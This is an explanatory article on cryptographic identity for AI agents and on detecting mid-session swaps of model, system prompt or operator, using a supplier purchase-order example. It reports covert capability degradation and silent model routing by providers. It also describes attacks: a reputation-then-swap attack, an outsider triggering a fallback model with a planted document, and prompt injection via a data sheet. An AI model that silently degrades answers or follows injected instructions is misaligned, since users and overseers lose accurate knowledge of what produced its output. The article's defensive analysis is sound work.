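# Cryptographic identity for AI agents: signing sessions and detecting a change of model, prompt or operator

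## The parts of an AI agent and the cryptography used to identify it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. Software gives the model its instructions, carries out whatever action the model chooses, feeds back the result and repeats. Besides the model, an agent has a *system prompt*, which is the standing instructions the model receives before the conversation, tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and usually some memory. The *operator* is the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent and is responsible for it. The *provider* is the company that supplies the model's output to the operator. The same company can be both operator and provider.

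To give an agent a cryptographic identity, the operator creates a secret key and has the agent's software sign messages with it. Anyone who deals with the agent can check that a message came from a holder of that key. But the operator can replace the model, the prompt, the tools or the memory while the agent keeps its name and key.

This became a practical problem once agents began to act on systems that belong to other people. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo's *Back to the Future*, posted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on August 27, 2026, describes agents that shop on Amazon, serve customers and write software. Fisher and Galluzzo report that people commonly give such agents their own logins, and a business may then struggle to tell the agent from the person. They argue that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever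 operates it. It is less clear what that identity should include. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* which metadata an agent's identity needs, and whether the metadata should stay fixed or vary with the task. Their project starts with agents inside an enterprise and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

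A customer's agent can change while a business is taking its order. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent orders pump parts from a supplier. Their *session*, one continuous run of exchanges that share a context, lasts 12 turns, and in each turn the agent sends a message and the supplier replies. In turns 1 to 6, they settle part numbers and prices. Just before turn 7, someone replaces the agent's model or its system prompt. The agent keeps the same name and key and goes on to settle quantities, the delivery address and payment. The supplier is the *verifier*, the party that must decide whether the agent is the one it claims to be.

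### What can change, and who can see it

| Part | What it is | Who can change it | Who can see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's answers | The provider; the operator, by requesting another model | The provider; the operator sees a model name |
| Decoding settings | Rules for picking each next word from the model's probabilities | The provider; the operator, where the provider allows it | Each sees its own settings |
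| System prompt | Standing instructions | The operator | The operator and the provider, which receives the text |
| Tools | Programs and services the model can call | The operator; whoever maintains the tool | The operator sees the tool's description, often not the code behind it |
| Memory | Notes that carry over between sessions | The operator; the agent, as it writes notes | The operator; the provider sees whatever notes enter the context |
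| Session | The record of exchanges so far | Usually the operator, which stores it | The operator; the supplier knows only the messages it sent and received |
| Operator | The party that answers for the agent | The parties to a sale or transfer | Those parties, and anyone they tell |
| Provider | The company that serves the answers | The operator, by sending its requests elsewhere | The operator |

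The supplier appears in only one row of the last column. When an operator runs a downloadable model on its own machines, it is its own provider, so no outside company sees anything either.

The weights are the most clearly labelled part of an agent. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID offered to developers refers to one fixed snapshot, and an updated version gets a new ID. For some older models, Anthropic also accepts shorter aliases that point to the newest dated snapshot, so an operator that uses an alias could get new weights without changing its code. The software around the model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can also change while the ID stays the same. Anthropic says an update of this kind is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently.

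Decoding settings give operators less control over a model's answers than they used to. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A setting called temperature makes the choice among them more or less random, and another called top-p excludes the unlikely ones. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can reject requests that set temperature or top-p. Operators can still choose how much reasoning the model does, which also changes its answers.

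The operator can easily rewrite the session. As Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, the operator normally sends the full conversation with every request, and it may have written the earlier answers itself instead of using Claude's. On many models the operator can also add a system instruction partway through, with the same authority as the original prompt. So at turn 7 the manufacturer could show the model a version of turns 1 to 6 that never took place. The supplier, which has its own copy of the messages, would notice only if the agent's later replies revealed the difference.

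Anthropic has started to check for some of these changes. According to the release notes for Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, a request fails if the operator's code has edited the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back a block of the model's reasoning from a later turn. The error message goes to the operator, not to the other party in the deal.

An agent's tools can change without the operator doing anything. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open format for connecting models to outside services. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, reports a survey of more than 1,900 servers that offer tools this way, of which 99.4% had no cryptographic identity check, no message signing and no protection against replayed messages. An agent that connects to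 such a server cannot tell whether someone has tampered with a tool's definition.

Even a company that controls every part can take weeks to notice what its own changes have done. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, the company traced complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three changes:

- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
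- On March 26 it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16 it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of replies. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance.

The product kept its name throughout, and none of these updates changed the model's weights. Anthropic was both operator and provider and could read its own code, but it still found the first complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and tracking down the bug alone took more than a week. The supplier, with only a dozen messages about pump parts, would find such changes much harder to detect.

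### Hashes, keys and signatures

A *hash* is a fixed-length number that a public formula computes from any piece of data. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a one-line order or a large file of weights into 256 bits. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If the manufacturer sends the supplier the hash of a contract, it cannot later pass off an altered contract as the original. Sharif points out that it does not matter who computed the hash, because anyone who has the file can compute it again.

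That last condition matters for agents because the supplier does not have the manufacturer's system prompt. If the manufacturer reports the same prompt hash at turn 1 and turn 12, the supplier learns only that the two reported hashes match. It cannot tell from them whether the model received that prompt.

A *keypair* is two numbers that a program generates together. The operator keeps the private half, the *signing key*, secret and gives the public half to everyone. Working out the private half from the public one would take more computation than anyone has. With the signing key $sk$, the agent's software computes a *digital signature* $\sigma$ on a message $m$, and the supplier checks it with the public key $pk$:

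$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

If anyone changes "400 seals" to "4,000 seals" on the way, the check fails. Without $sk$, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a message the key has not already signed.

The inputs to the first formula are a key and a message, and do not include the weights, the prompt or the tools. In an ordinary design, the model outputs text and the operator's software signs it. If the operator switches to another model, the same software signs the new model's text with the same key, and the supplier's check still accepts it.

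The supplier also can't tell from a valid signature alone who owns the public key. An agent can generate a keypair in a moment and attach any name to it, and Sharif argues that the other side has no basis for accepting the claim. A *certificate* provides that basis. It is a statement, such as "this public key belongs to the manufacturer's purchasing agent", that an issuer signs with its own key. If the supplier already has the issuer's public key and trusts the issuer's checks, it can accept the name, which is only as reliable as those checks.

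Certificates carry an *expiry time*, after which the supplier should reject them. Someone who steals a signing key can therefore use it only until the certificate expires, or until the issuer withdraws the certificate and the supplier learns of the withdrawal.

A signature on "send 400 seals" still verifies tomorrow, so an eavesdropper who recorded the message could send it again, and the supplier would ship another 400. To prevent this, the agent's software includes a *nonce*, a number it uses only once, in the text it signs. The supplier keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and refuses repeats. If each message also has an expiry time, the supplier can delete a nonce once its message expires, which keeps the list short.

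### Why a shared API key is weaker

Many agents use none of this and instead identify themselves with an API key, a long secret string that the operator's software sends with each request. Anthropic, for example, requires a key in the header of every request to its service. Anyone who sees the key can send requests that look just like the operator's. NIST notes that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and states that static API keys "do not prove identity".

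An agent that signs its messages never sends its private key. The supplier receives the message, the signature and the public key, but neither it nor an eavesdropper can use these to sign a new message. This matters if the manufacturer later denies having ordered 4,000 seals. If the agent had used an API key, the supplier's records would not convince an outsider, because the supplier has seen the key and could have made up the request itself. With a signed order, the supplier can show a signature that it could not have produced.

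*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a version of this for individual web requests. For every request, the agent creates a new signature covering the address it is calling, the type of request, the time and a nonce, so a thief who captures one request cannot make another. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under which automated programs sign their web requests, builds on the same idea. Current practice is well behind these proposals. According to figures the paper cites, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as parties with their own identities.

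Providers can make a leaked API key less useful without replacing it. According to its release notes, Anthropic has let organisations list the network addresses from which it will accept their requests since November 5, 2026. This blocks someone who tries to use a stolen key from an unlisted address, but it can't distinguish two programs that share a key and run behind the same address. Signing keys can also be stolen. Someone who breaks into the manufacturer's server and copies the signing key can sign anything, but an API key is more exposed because it is sent with every request.

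### The supplier's three questions

Suppose the manufacturer has done all of this properly. The message at turn 7 arrives with a valid signature, a new nonce and a certificate that has not expired. The supplier still has three things to find out:

1. Is this the same key holder as before?
2. Are the same model and system prompt producing the messages?
3. Is the same party responsible for them?

In the purchasing example the answers are yes, no and yes, but other events give other combinations. When the manufacturer replaces an old key on schedule, only the key changes. When it sells its purchasing division along with the servers, the signatures, model and prompt may all continue as before, but a different company now owes the supplier money.

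*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's identity along similar lines, with separate layers for the key, the delegation from a responsible human, what the model is and how it behaves. It also describes the swap as an attack in which someone registers a valid identifier, builds a good reputation under it and then quietly replaces the model with a malicious one. Otsuka and colleagues find the same gap in every current mechanism they reviewed. Each authenticates what they call the container, such as a token or a certificate, but not the weights or the system prompt.

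So answering the second question requires evidence other than the signature. That evidence might come from *attestation*, in which hardware signs a statement about the code or data that a machine loaded, or from a *fingerprint*, a statistical pattern in a model's answers that helps distinguish it from other models.

A supplier that sells standard parts for payment in advance may not want to go to that trouble, since it may care only about who pays. But suppose the manufacturer said at turn 2 that the agent's instructions cap any order at $20,000, and the supplier skipped its usual credit check as a result. The supplier relied on a system prompt that may no longer have been in place at turn 7.

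## Swapping the model or the prompt during a session

A *swap* is the replacement of an agent's model or system prompt while its name and session continue. For example, a newer model might take over the manufacturer's purchasing agent at turn 7 and carry on from the prices that the old model agreed in turns 1 to 6. It is not a swap if the agent finishes one order on Monday and the manufacturer upgrades its model before it starts a new session on Tuesday.

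Changing only a model's settings does not count as a swap. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time in ChatGPT in January 2026 and mistakenly reduced it for the Extended setting too. Users who had chosen Extended got less reasoning until February 4. The model was still GPT-5.2 Thinking, but a user with a hard problem might have minded the change as much as a swap.

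### Kinds of swap

| Who makes the swap | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Sends requests to another model, or changes the prompt on the way | In March 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 and continued open ChatGPT conversations on newer models |
| Reseller | Passes requests to a model other than the one the operator chose | A reseller charges the manufacturer for a large model and uses a small one from turn 7 |
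| Operator | Changes the model name or the prompt in its own requests | The manufacturer moves its agent to a cheaper model at turn 7 |
| Insider | Uses access at one of these companies without permission | An unauthorised edit changed the prompt of the chatbot Grok in May 2025 |
| Outside attacker | Breaks into one of these companies' systems | A thief adds a new delivery address to the purchasing agent's prompt |

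It can be hard to tell from outside whether anyone has made a swap. In July 2026, GitHub automatically rerouted requests for GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, while the model's supplier was returning errors (GitHub, 2026). The requests may have gone to a different model, which would be a swap by a reseller, or to other machines running GPT-5.3 Codex, which would not. GitHub at least posted the rerouting on its status page, whereas some resellers lie about which model they serve.

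Companies vary in how openly they disclose model swaps. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that check GPT-5.3-Codex traffic for signs of risky cybersecurity work and reroute flagged traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work. The request logs name the model that answered, but OpenAI was slower to add notices to the product itself, starting with a test version of its command-line tool. Until the notices appeared, a programmer who didn't check the logs could use GPT-5.2 while believing it was GPT-5.3-Codex.

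A swap is authorised if the company in charge of the model or prompt approved it, even if the people on the other side of the session did not agree to it. For example, OpenAI was entitled to retire GPT-5.1, but users in the middle of a conversation did not choose its replacement.

Swaps also differ in how long they last. The retirement of GPT-5.1 affected every later turn of a conversation, but a provider can send one message to another model and then switch back. Brief swaps are harder to catch. If a different model writes only turn 7, in which the agent gives the delivery address, the supplier sees eleven ordinary messages and one that may read a little oddly.

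### ChatGPT's safety router, September 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon use the router to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected".

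Users noticed the switching in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained it in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. The router switched models for single messages, then returned to the default model. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Users got no other notice, according to the news site The Decoder.

In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025), a user, examined the technical data that came with each answer in 48 exchanges. A field called `model_slug` named the model that had answered. GPT-5 answered "Distil that last reply for me", but a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", in which Lex used a pet name for the chatbot.

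One pair of messages from one user is weak evidence for Lex's conclusion that any show of affection could trigger the router, because the conversation before each message may also have mattered. Turley's statement partly supports the conclusion, since he spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress. There is stronger evidence that a different model answered, because OpenAI itself supplied the label in `model_slug`.

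If OpenAI had signed only the text of every answer, both of Lex's answers would have carried valid signatures, because both came from OpenAI. If it had signed the text together with `model_slug`, Lex could have proved to anyone which model wrote each answer. Instead, readers had to trust that Lex had copied the data correctly. But the app did not display the model label, so even a signed label would not have alerted a user who never looked for it.

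The same problem came up again in 2026. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a translator described a sudden change in tone. The translator's exported chat data showed GPT-5.5 Thinking as the selected model, but every message listed GPT-5.4 Thinking as the model that answered. OpenAI's support staff told the translator that an internal team was investigating. A signature over those fields would at least have let an outsider confirm that the export was genuine.

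On October 3, 2025, OpenAI's router began sending distressed users to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI said now handled these conversations as well as the slower reasoning model. In December, OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest plan. The Decoder, citing WIRED, attributes the removal to a fall in daily use, since reasoning models could take minutes to answer.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard, June 2026

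On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but Anthropic added classifiers that check each request for dangerous subjects. When a classifier blocked a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead, and the user could see that Opus had answered.

Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, copied the relevant passage from the 319-page system card, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, before Anthropic replaced it. Fable 5 would go on answering these requests, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user. The passage listed some of the methods:

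- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives.
- *Steering vectors* are lists of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights, often extra ones, and leaving the rest alone.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Prompt modification is a prompt swap, and fine-tuning is in effect a model swap. Steering vectors are a borderline case because they leave the prompt and weights unchanged, but the answers still come from something other than the ordinary Fable 5.

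According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), the company did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes several critics who were not persuaded. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to tools for his research "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own research, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would help people who argue that companies use AI safety to justify monopolies.

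Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised. It said it would visibly send these requests to Opus 4.8 and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

A signature would have been even less useful here than with ChatGPT's router. Fable 5 wrote the weakened answers, so a signed response naming "Claude Fable 5" as the model would have been accurate. To reveal the change, Anthropic would have had to sign a record of the prompt as the model received it, along with any steering vectors and extra weights. A company that wants to hide an intervention can still leave it out of the record, because the signature proves that the record came from the company but not that it is complete.

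### The edit to Grok's prompt, May 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users who address it on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions a user who wanted to check a baseball player's salary and got a discussion of South African politics. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

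xAI took more than a day to explain. In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, it said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, which told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got around xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or publish the edit, but it promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that the culprit was an insider. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

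Grok also generated an explanation for one user, which was that a "rogue employee" had tampered with its prompts. This is poor evidence because a model can generate a plausible story about itself without any record of who edited its prompt.

If xAI had signed only the text of Grok's replies, the bad replies would still have had valid signatures. The edit took place inside xAI, before the model wrote anything, and the model itself had not changed. If the signature had also covered a hash of the system prompt, a reader of a thread that started before 3:15 could have seen that the hash differed between earlier and later replies.

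Approved edits change the hash too, so the reader would also need a list of approved prompts. xAI's GitHub page could have served as that list if the company had kept it complete. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a prompt that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison found that this text was missing from the published history. xAI was updating the page by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt.

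Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, wanted companies to do more than publish their prompts. Just after the May edit, she called on them to disclose when they manually adjust a model's behaviour and to keep audit trails for its outputs.

### How a provider can declare a swap

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how a provider can report a model swap in machine-readable form. It covers swaps triggered when a safety classifier blocks a request. These swaps happen only if the operator has opted in. Otherwise, the blocked request returns a refusal.

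Suppose the purchasing agent runs on Claude Fable 5, and the manufacturer has named Opus 4.8 as its fallback. At the end of turn 6, the supplier sends a data sheet for seals used in pumps that handle toxic chemicals. At turn 7 the following happens:

1. The manufacturer's software sends the whole conversation, including the data sheet, to Fable 5.
2. A classifier blocks the request before Fable 5 has written anything, and Anthropic runs the same request on Opus 4.8.
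3. The manufacturer receives a single response. The `model` field contains the ID of Opus 4.8, although the software asked for Fable 5.
4. The content of the response starts with a *fallback block*. This gives the model that declined, the model that took over and the reason, for example a refusal in the category "bio".
5. A list called `usage.iterations` has an entry for each attempt. Fable 5's attempt appears as an ordinary `message` with no output, and Opus 4.8's appears as a `fallback_message`.

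The supplier set off this swap without knowing it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. An outsider who knew which subjects trigger them could therefore switch someone else's agent to a different model by sending it a document about one of those subjects.

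Anthropic keeps a hash of the conversation so far, together with the model that answered, for about an hour. During that time, *sticky routing* sends later requests in the conversation straight to Opus 4.8, because the classifier would probably block Fable 5 again. No model declined at turn 8, so the response has no fallback block. Software that looks only for the block would log a swap at turn 7 and wrongly record a return to Fable 5 at turn 8, when Opus 4.8 was still writing the messages.

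| What happened | `model` field | Fallback block | `usage.iterations` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answers | Fable 5 | None | No `fallback_message` |
| Classifier blocks Fable 5 before it writes; Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 | At the start | `message` for Fable 5, `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8 |
| Classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer; Opus 4.8 finishes it | Fable 5 at the start of the stream | Where Opus 4.8 takes over | The same two entries, at the end of the stream |
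| Sticky routing sends a later turn to Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | None | `fallback_message` only |

In a streamed answer, text arrives as the model writes it, so the `model` field may arrive before the swap happens. Opus 4.8 then continues Fable 5's unfinished text, and the manufacturer's software may sign a message that two models wrote. The software can detect this only by reading the fallback block in the middle or the list at the end.

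A client should check the `model` field and the list of attempts on every turn, because sticky routing is not guaranteed. Anthropic warns that it may retry the requested model at any time, so a session could go from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and back within a few turns. Ordinary error monitoring will miss these switches because a blocked request still returns a success code. The client must also check that the final answer is not a refusal, since a fallback model can decline too.

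These swaps can be common in some kinds of work. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, a safety refusal moved the rest of the task to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights without those safeguards, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. A purchasing agent would presumably trigger these safeguards much less often than a coding agent.

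Everything Anthropic reports goes to the manufacturer. The supplier gets Opus 4.8's text under the manufacturer's usual signature. Opus 4.8 has read the earlier messages and may well write similarly. The manufacturer could forward the `model` field and the list of attempts, but unless Anthropic signed them, the supplier would have to trust that nobody had edited them.

The manufacturer can also swap models without leaving a trace in this record. If its own code sends the turn 7 request directly to Opus 4.8, Anthropic sees an ordinary request for that model and has no reason to add a fallback block. The record covers only models, so it would not show a rewritten system prompt either.

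### Should a provider ever switch silently?

OpenAI had a good safety reason for its router. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians compared answers to difficult mental health conversations and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Someone who is thinking about suicide is unlikely to switch to a safer model, so it may help if the company switches for them. OpenAI also points out that because these conversations are so rare, any system that catches enough of them will flag some harmless ones too.

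All of this supports switching models, but OpenAI could have switched them and still labeled the answer. The label would have shown users like Lex when the router had misjudged them. It might embarrass someone in distress, which is a fair reason to word it carefully.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for keeping the safeguard hidden. People can probe a visible safeguard, for example by rewording a request until it gets through, so the company has to spend time making it robust. Hiding the safeguard allowed narrower targeting and, according to Anthropic, let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

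This argument seems to have some merit. Anthropic describes its current, visible safeguards as intentionally broad and warns people who do routine security work to expect frequent fallbacks. But the claim of very few false positives came from Anthropic, and the people best placed to correct it did not know they were affected. A researcher with a legitimate question would have received a poor answer and blamed the model, but now sees a notice and can report the mistake.

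Silent switching also makes results hard to reproduce. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Fortune (2025) that he believed GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of the same query to different models, though he could not confirm it. Anyone who tests such a system may get different results from the same question and not know why. A researcher who tested how well Fable 5 could design training infrastructure would also have measured the effect of its hidden safeguard. The Terminal-Bench score is easier to interpret because Anthropic could count the fallbacks and publish the number.

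Switching models also raises the issue of consent. Lex argued that OpenAI was delivering a different product from the one the user had selected, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many paying customers felt the same way. OpenAI had announced the plan on September 2, but the announcement covered acute distress and would not have led anyone to expect a switch after a friendly remark.

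A provider can also stop instead of switching models. In the Claude apps, users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model. OpenAI warned developers that suspicious cybersecurity traffic to GPT-5.3-Codex could return an error, according to a post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on its forum. An error is acceptable for a purchasing agent, which can wait, but it would be a bad response to a person in crisis.

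The supplier in the pump order is in a weaker position than any of these users, because it has no account with the provider and no setting to change. It needs to know that a different model wrote turn 7 so that it can decide whether to run the credit check after all. It doesn't need to know which classifier blocked the request, and the manufacturer may have good reasons to keep that private.

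## When a changed agent counts as the same agent

Whether the purchasing agent at turn 7 is still the agent from turn 6 depends on what "the same" means. A lawyer chasing an unpaid invoice would consider it the same agent if the manufacturer still accepts responsibility for the order, while an engineer trying to rerun the negotiation would consider it a different one if the weights had changed.

### Four criteria

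*Identical components* is the strictest criterion. The verifier fixes a list of parts, such as the weights, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the decoding settings, and compares their hashes at two times $t$ and $t'$. The agent is the same if

$$H(c_i(t)) = H(c_i(t')) \quad \text{for every part } c_i \text{ on the list.}$$

Memory can't be one of the components that define an agent's identity, because an agent that writes itself a note after each message would then count as a new agent every time.

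*Authorised succession* lets any part of an agent change if whoever controlled the previous version, either its key holder or its operator, approves. Each version names the one before it and carries that approval. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for software that records such changes, defines continuity as an "unbroken, authorized lineage" on one branch, so two rival successors cannot both continue the lineage. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) builds on this design and checks the records of a change against a stated policy. It does not claim that the old and new agents are literally one thing.

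*Matching behaviour* ignores how the agent is built and compares what it does. In the version that Ramil and colleagues propose, the verifier measures attributes such as response time and refusal rate over a period, and the agent passes if

$$|b_a - \bar{b}_a| \le \tau_a \quad \text{for every attribute } a,$$

where $b_a$ is the new measurement, $\bar{b}_a$ the baseline and $\tau_a$ the tolerance. In their worked example, a trading bot normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45. A reading of 280 raises an alarm and a reading of 230 does not. The baseline has to stay fixed. If the verifier updates it after every check, a bot that slows from 200 to 240 and then to 280 passes twice, although it would fail a comparison with its original self.

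The baseline can also be a specification instead of past behaviour. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether agents behave consistently with a declared description of their values and commitments. It explicitly does not address whether two runs belong to the same security principal.

*Same accountable party* holds if the same person or company answers for what the agent did at both times. The software can change completely.

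### Five hard cases

Suppose the model behind the manufacturer's agent changes and the key stays the same. The components are no longer identical, because the weights differ, but the manufacturer is still responsible for the agent. Someone would have to measure the behaviour to know whether it matches. Whether the new agent counts as the old one's successor depends on what the manufacturer approved. If it entered the new model's ID, it approved that model. If it uses an alias that the provider has pointed at a new snapshot, it approved only receiving updates in general, and the verifier has to decide in its policy whether that is enough.

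*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) makes the fullest case for treating an updated agent as the same agent. It defines the lasting agent as an identity record, a memory and a *body*, which includes the agent's code, prompts, tools and policies. The model and the server only run the agent. When an agent moves to a new model, its identity version and body revision must stay the same, and its memory may grow but not silently reset. Rewriting the system prompt changes the body and needs separate approval.

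Zhao and Zhao moved one working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and from one chat service to another. The agent kept its identity, its memory and 22 task numbers. In a separate supervised study, they sent simple tasks from Codex to a service called Muse and back. All five ordinary round trips passed every check at the first attempt, although they did not know which model Muse was running. They claim only that the records and the authority carried over, since the tests do not establish that the agent behaves the same way on each model. A verifier who relied on authorised succession alone would therefore accept an agent even if its model was unknown.

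Lowering numerical precision is a smaller change. Providers can round a model's weights, for instance from 16 bits each to 8, to make the model cheaper to run. Each weight changes only slightly, but the hashes no longer match, and comparing them doesn't reveal how small the change was. The model's behaviour may well stay within normal variation, but only testing can confirm this.

Copying causes the opposite problem. If the manufacturer installs the same key, model and prompt on two machines, the copies should behave alike. But if the prompt caps any order at $20,000, each copy could independently place a $20,000 order. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists which copy is the original as an open question for the field. Zhao and Zhao allow only one copy to hold the authority to continue. Before a move, the operator *fences* the old copy so that its software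 refuses further work, and the new copy gets a higher sequence number. This works only if both copies follow these rules. A thief's copy with working credentials would ignore the fence, so someone would have to revoke the credentials, or the service it contacts would have to check the sequence number.

When the same weights and prompt pass to a new operator, only the accountable party has to change. The agent still counts as the same agent if the old operator approved the handover, as in a sale, but not if someone stole the agent.

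When a router picks a model for each message, whether the agent counts as the same depends on which components the verifier lists. The agent stays the same between turns if the list contains the router's code and the models it can choose from, but it may change at every turn if the list contains the weights that produced each message. Identifying an agent by its behaviour raises a similar difficulty, because the average over a thousand messages can be steady while single messages differ considerably.

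The criteria disagree in every one of these cases:

| Case | Identical components | Authorised succession | Matching behaviour | Same accountable party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine model update, same key | No | Yes, if the operator's approval covers it | Unknown until measured | Yes |
| Same weights, lower precision | No | Yes, if the operator's approval covers it | Often, but needs a test | Yes |
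| Key, model and prompt copied to two machines | Yes, for both copies | For one copy at most | Yes, for both copies | Yes |
| Same weights and prompt, new owner | Yes | Yes, if the old operator approved | Yes | No |
| Router picks a model for each message | Depends on the list | Yes, if the operator approved the router | Depends on the models | Yes |

The supplier cannot look up most of these answers. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), which is about people's attachment to robots and similar companions, distinguishes between what a system preserves, the evidence its user receives, and the judgement the user then forms. The supplier must also judge from evidence, and so far it has only messages and signatures.

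### How researchers divide an agent's identity

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity: the trained model, the agent as configured with a prompt and tools, the *workload* or single running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. One configuration can run as thousands of workloads at once, so the manufacturer's two copies differ only as workloads. Access-control standards have often failed to distinguish clearly between configurations and workloads. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants at a recent Internet Engineering Task Force meeting discussed how imprecisely its engineers had distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it.

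Ramil and colleagues' four layers, which they call ABCD, line up fairly well with the criteria above:

- The *algorithmic* layer records a hash of the weights, the architecture, any fine-tuning and a snapshot of the configuration.
- The *behavioural* layer records measurements such as response time and refusal rate.
- The *cryptographic* layer holds the public key and an identifier derived from it.
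- The *delegation* layer names the owner and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

Only the identifier in the cryptographic layer must be unique. Ramil and colleagues call a model hash a "partial identifier" because all agents built from the same release share it.

The layers are meant to check one another, so that a swapped model can be detected by its behaviour. Ramil and colleagues prove that their test catches a swap if the swap pushes at least one measured attribute past its tolerance. This result is close to circular, because it assumes a change large enough for the test to detect. They acknowledge that the guarantee is conditional and that a stealthy swap can stay within every tolerance.

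Otsuka and colleagues argue that behaviour cannot serve as an identity signal, because the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. That is a good reason not to judge an agent by one message, but a pattern over many messages can still be stable. Their own research agenda includes building behavioural anomaly detection into credential checks.

They want it because of one of five gaps they find in current technology. No existing system can verify an agent's intent, trace authority reliably through a chain of several agents, or show that a validly credentialed agent is still following its principal and is the only copy. The other two gaps are that organisations cannot see what their agents are doing and that the cost of checking agents at scale is unknown. The credential gap matters most here. If hidden instructions in the supplier's data sheet took over the purchasing agent,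 its weights, system prompt, key and operator would all stay the same. Of the four criteria, only matching behaviour could reveal the change.

### Does a change of model bring a new mind?

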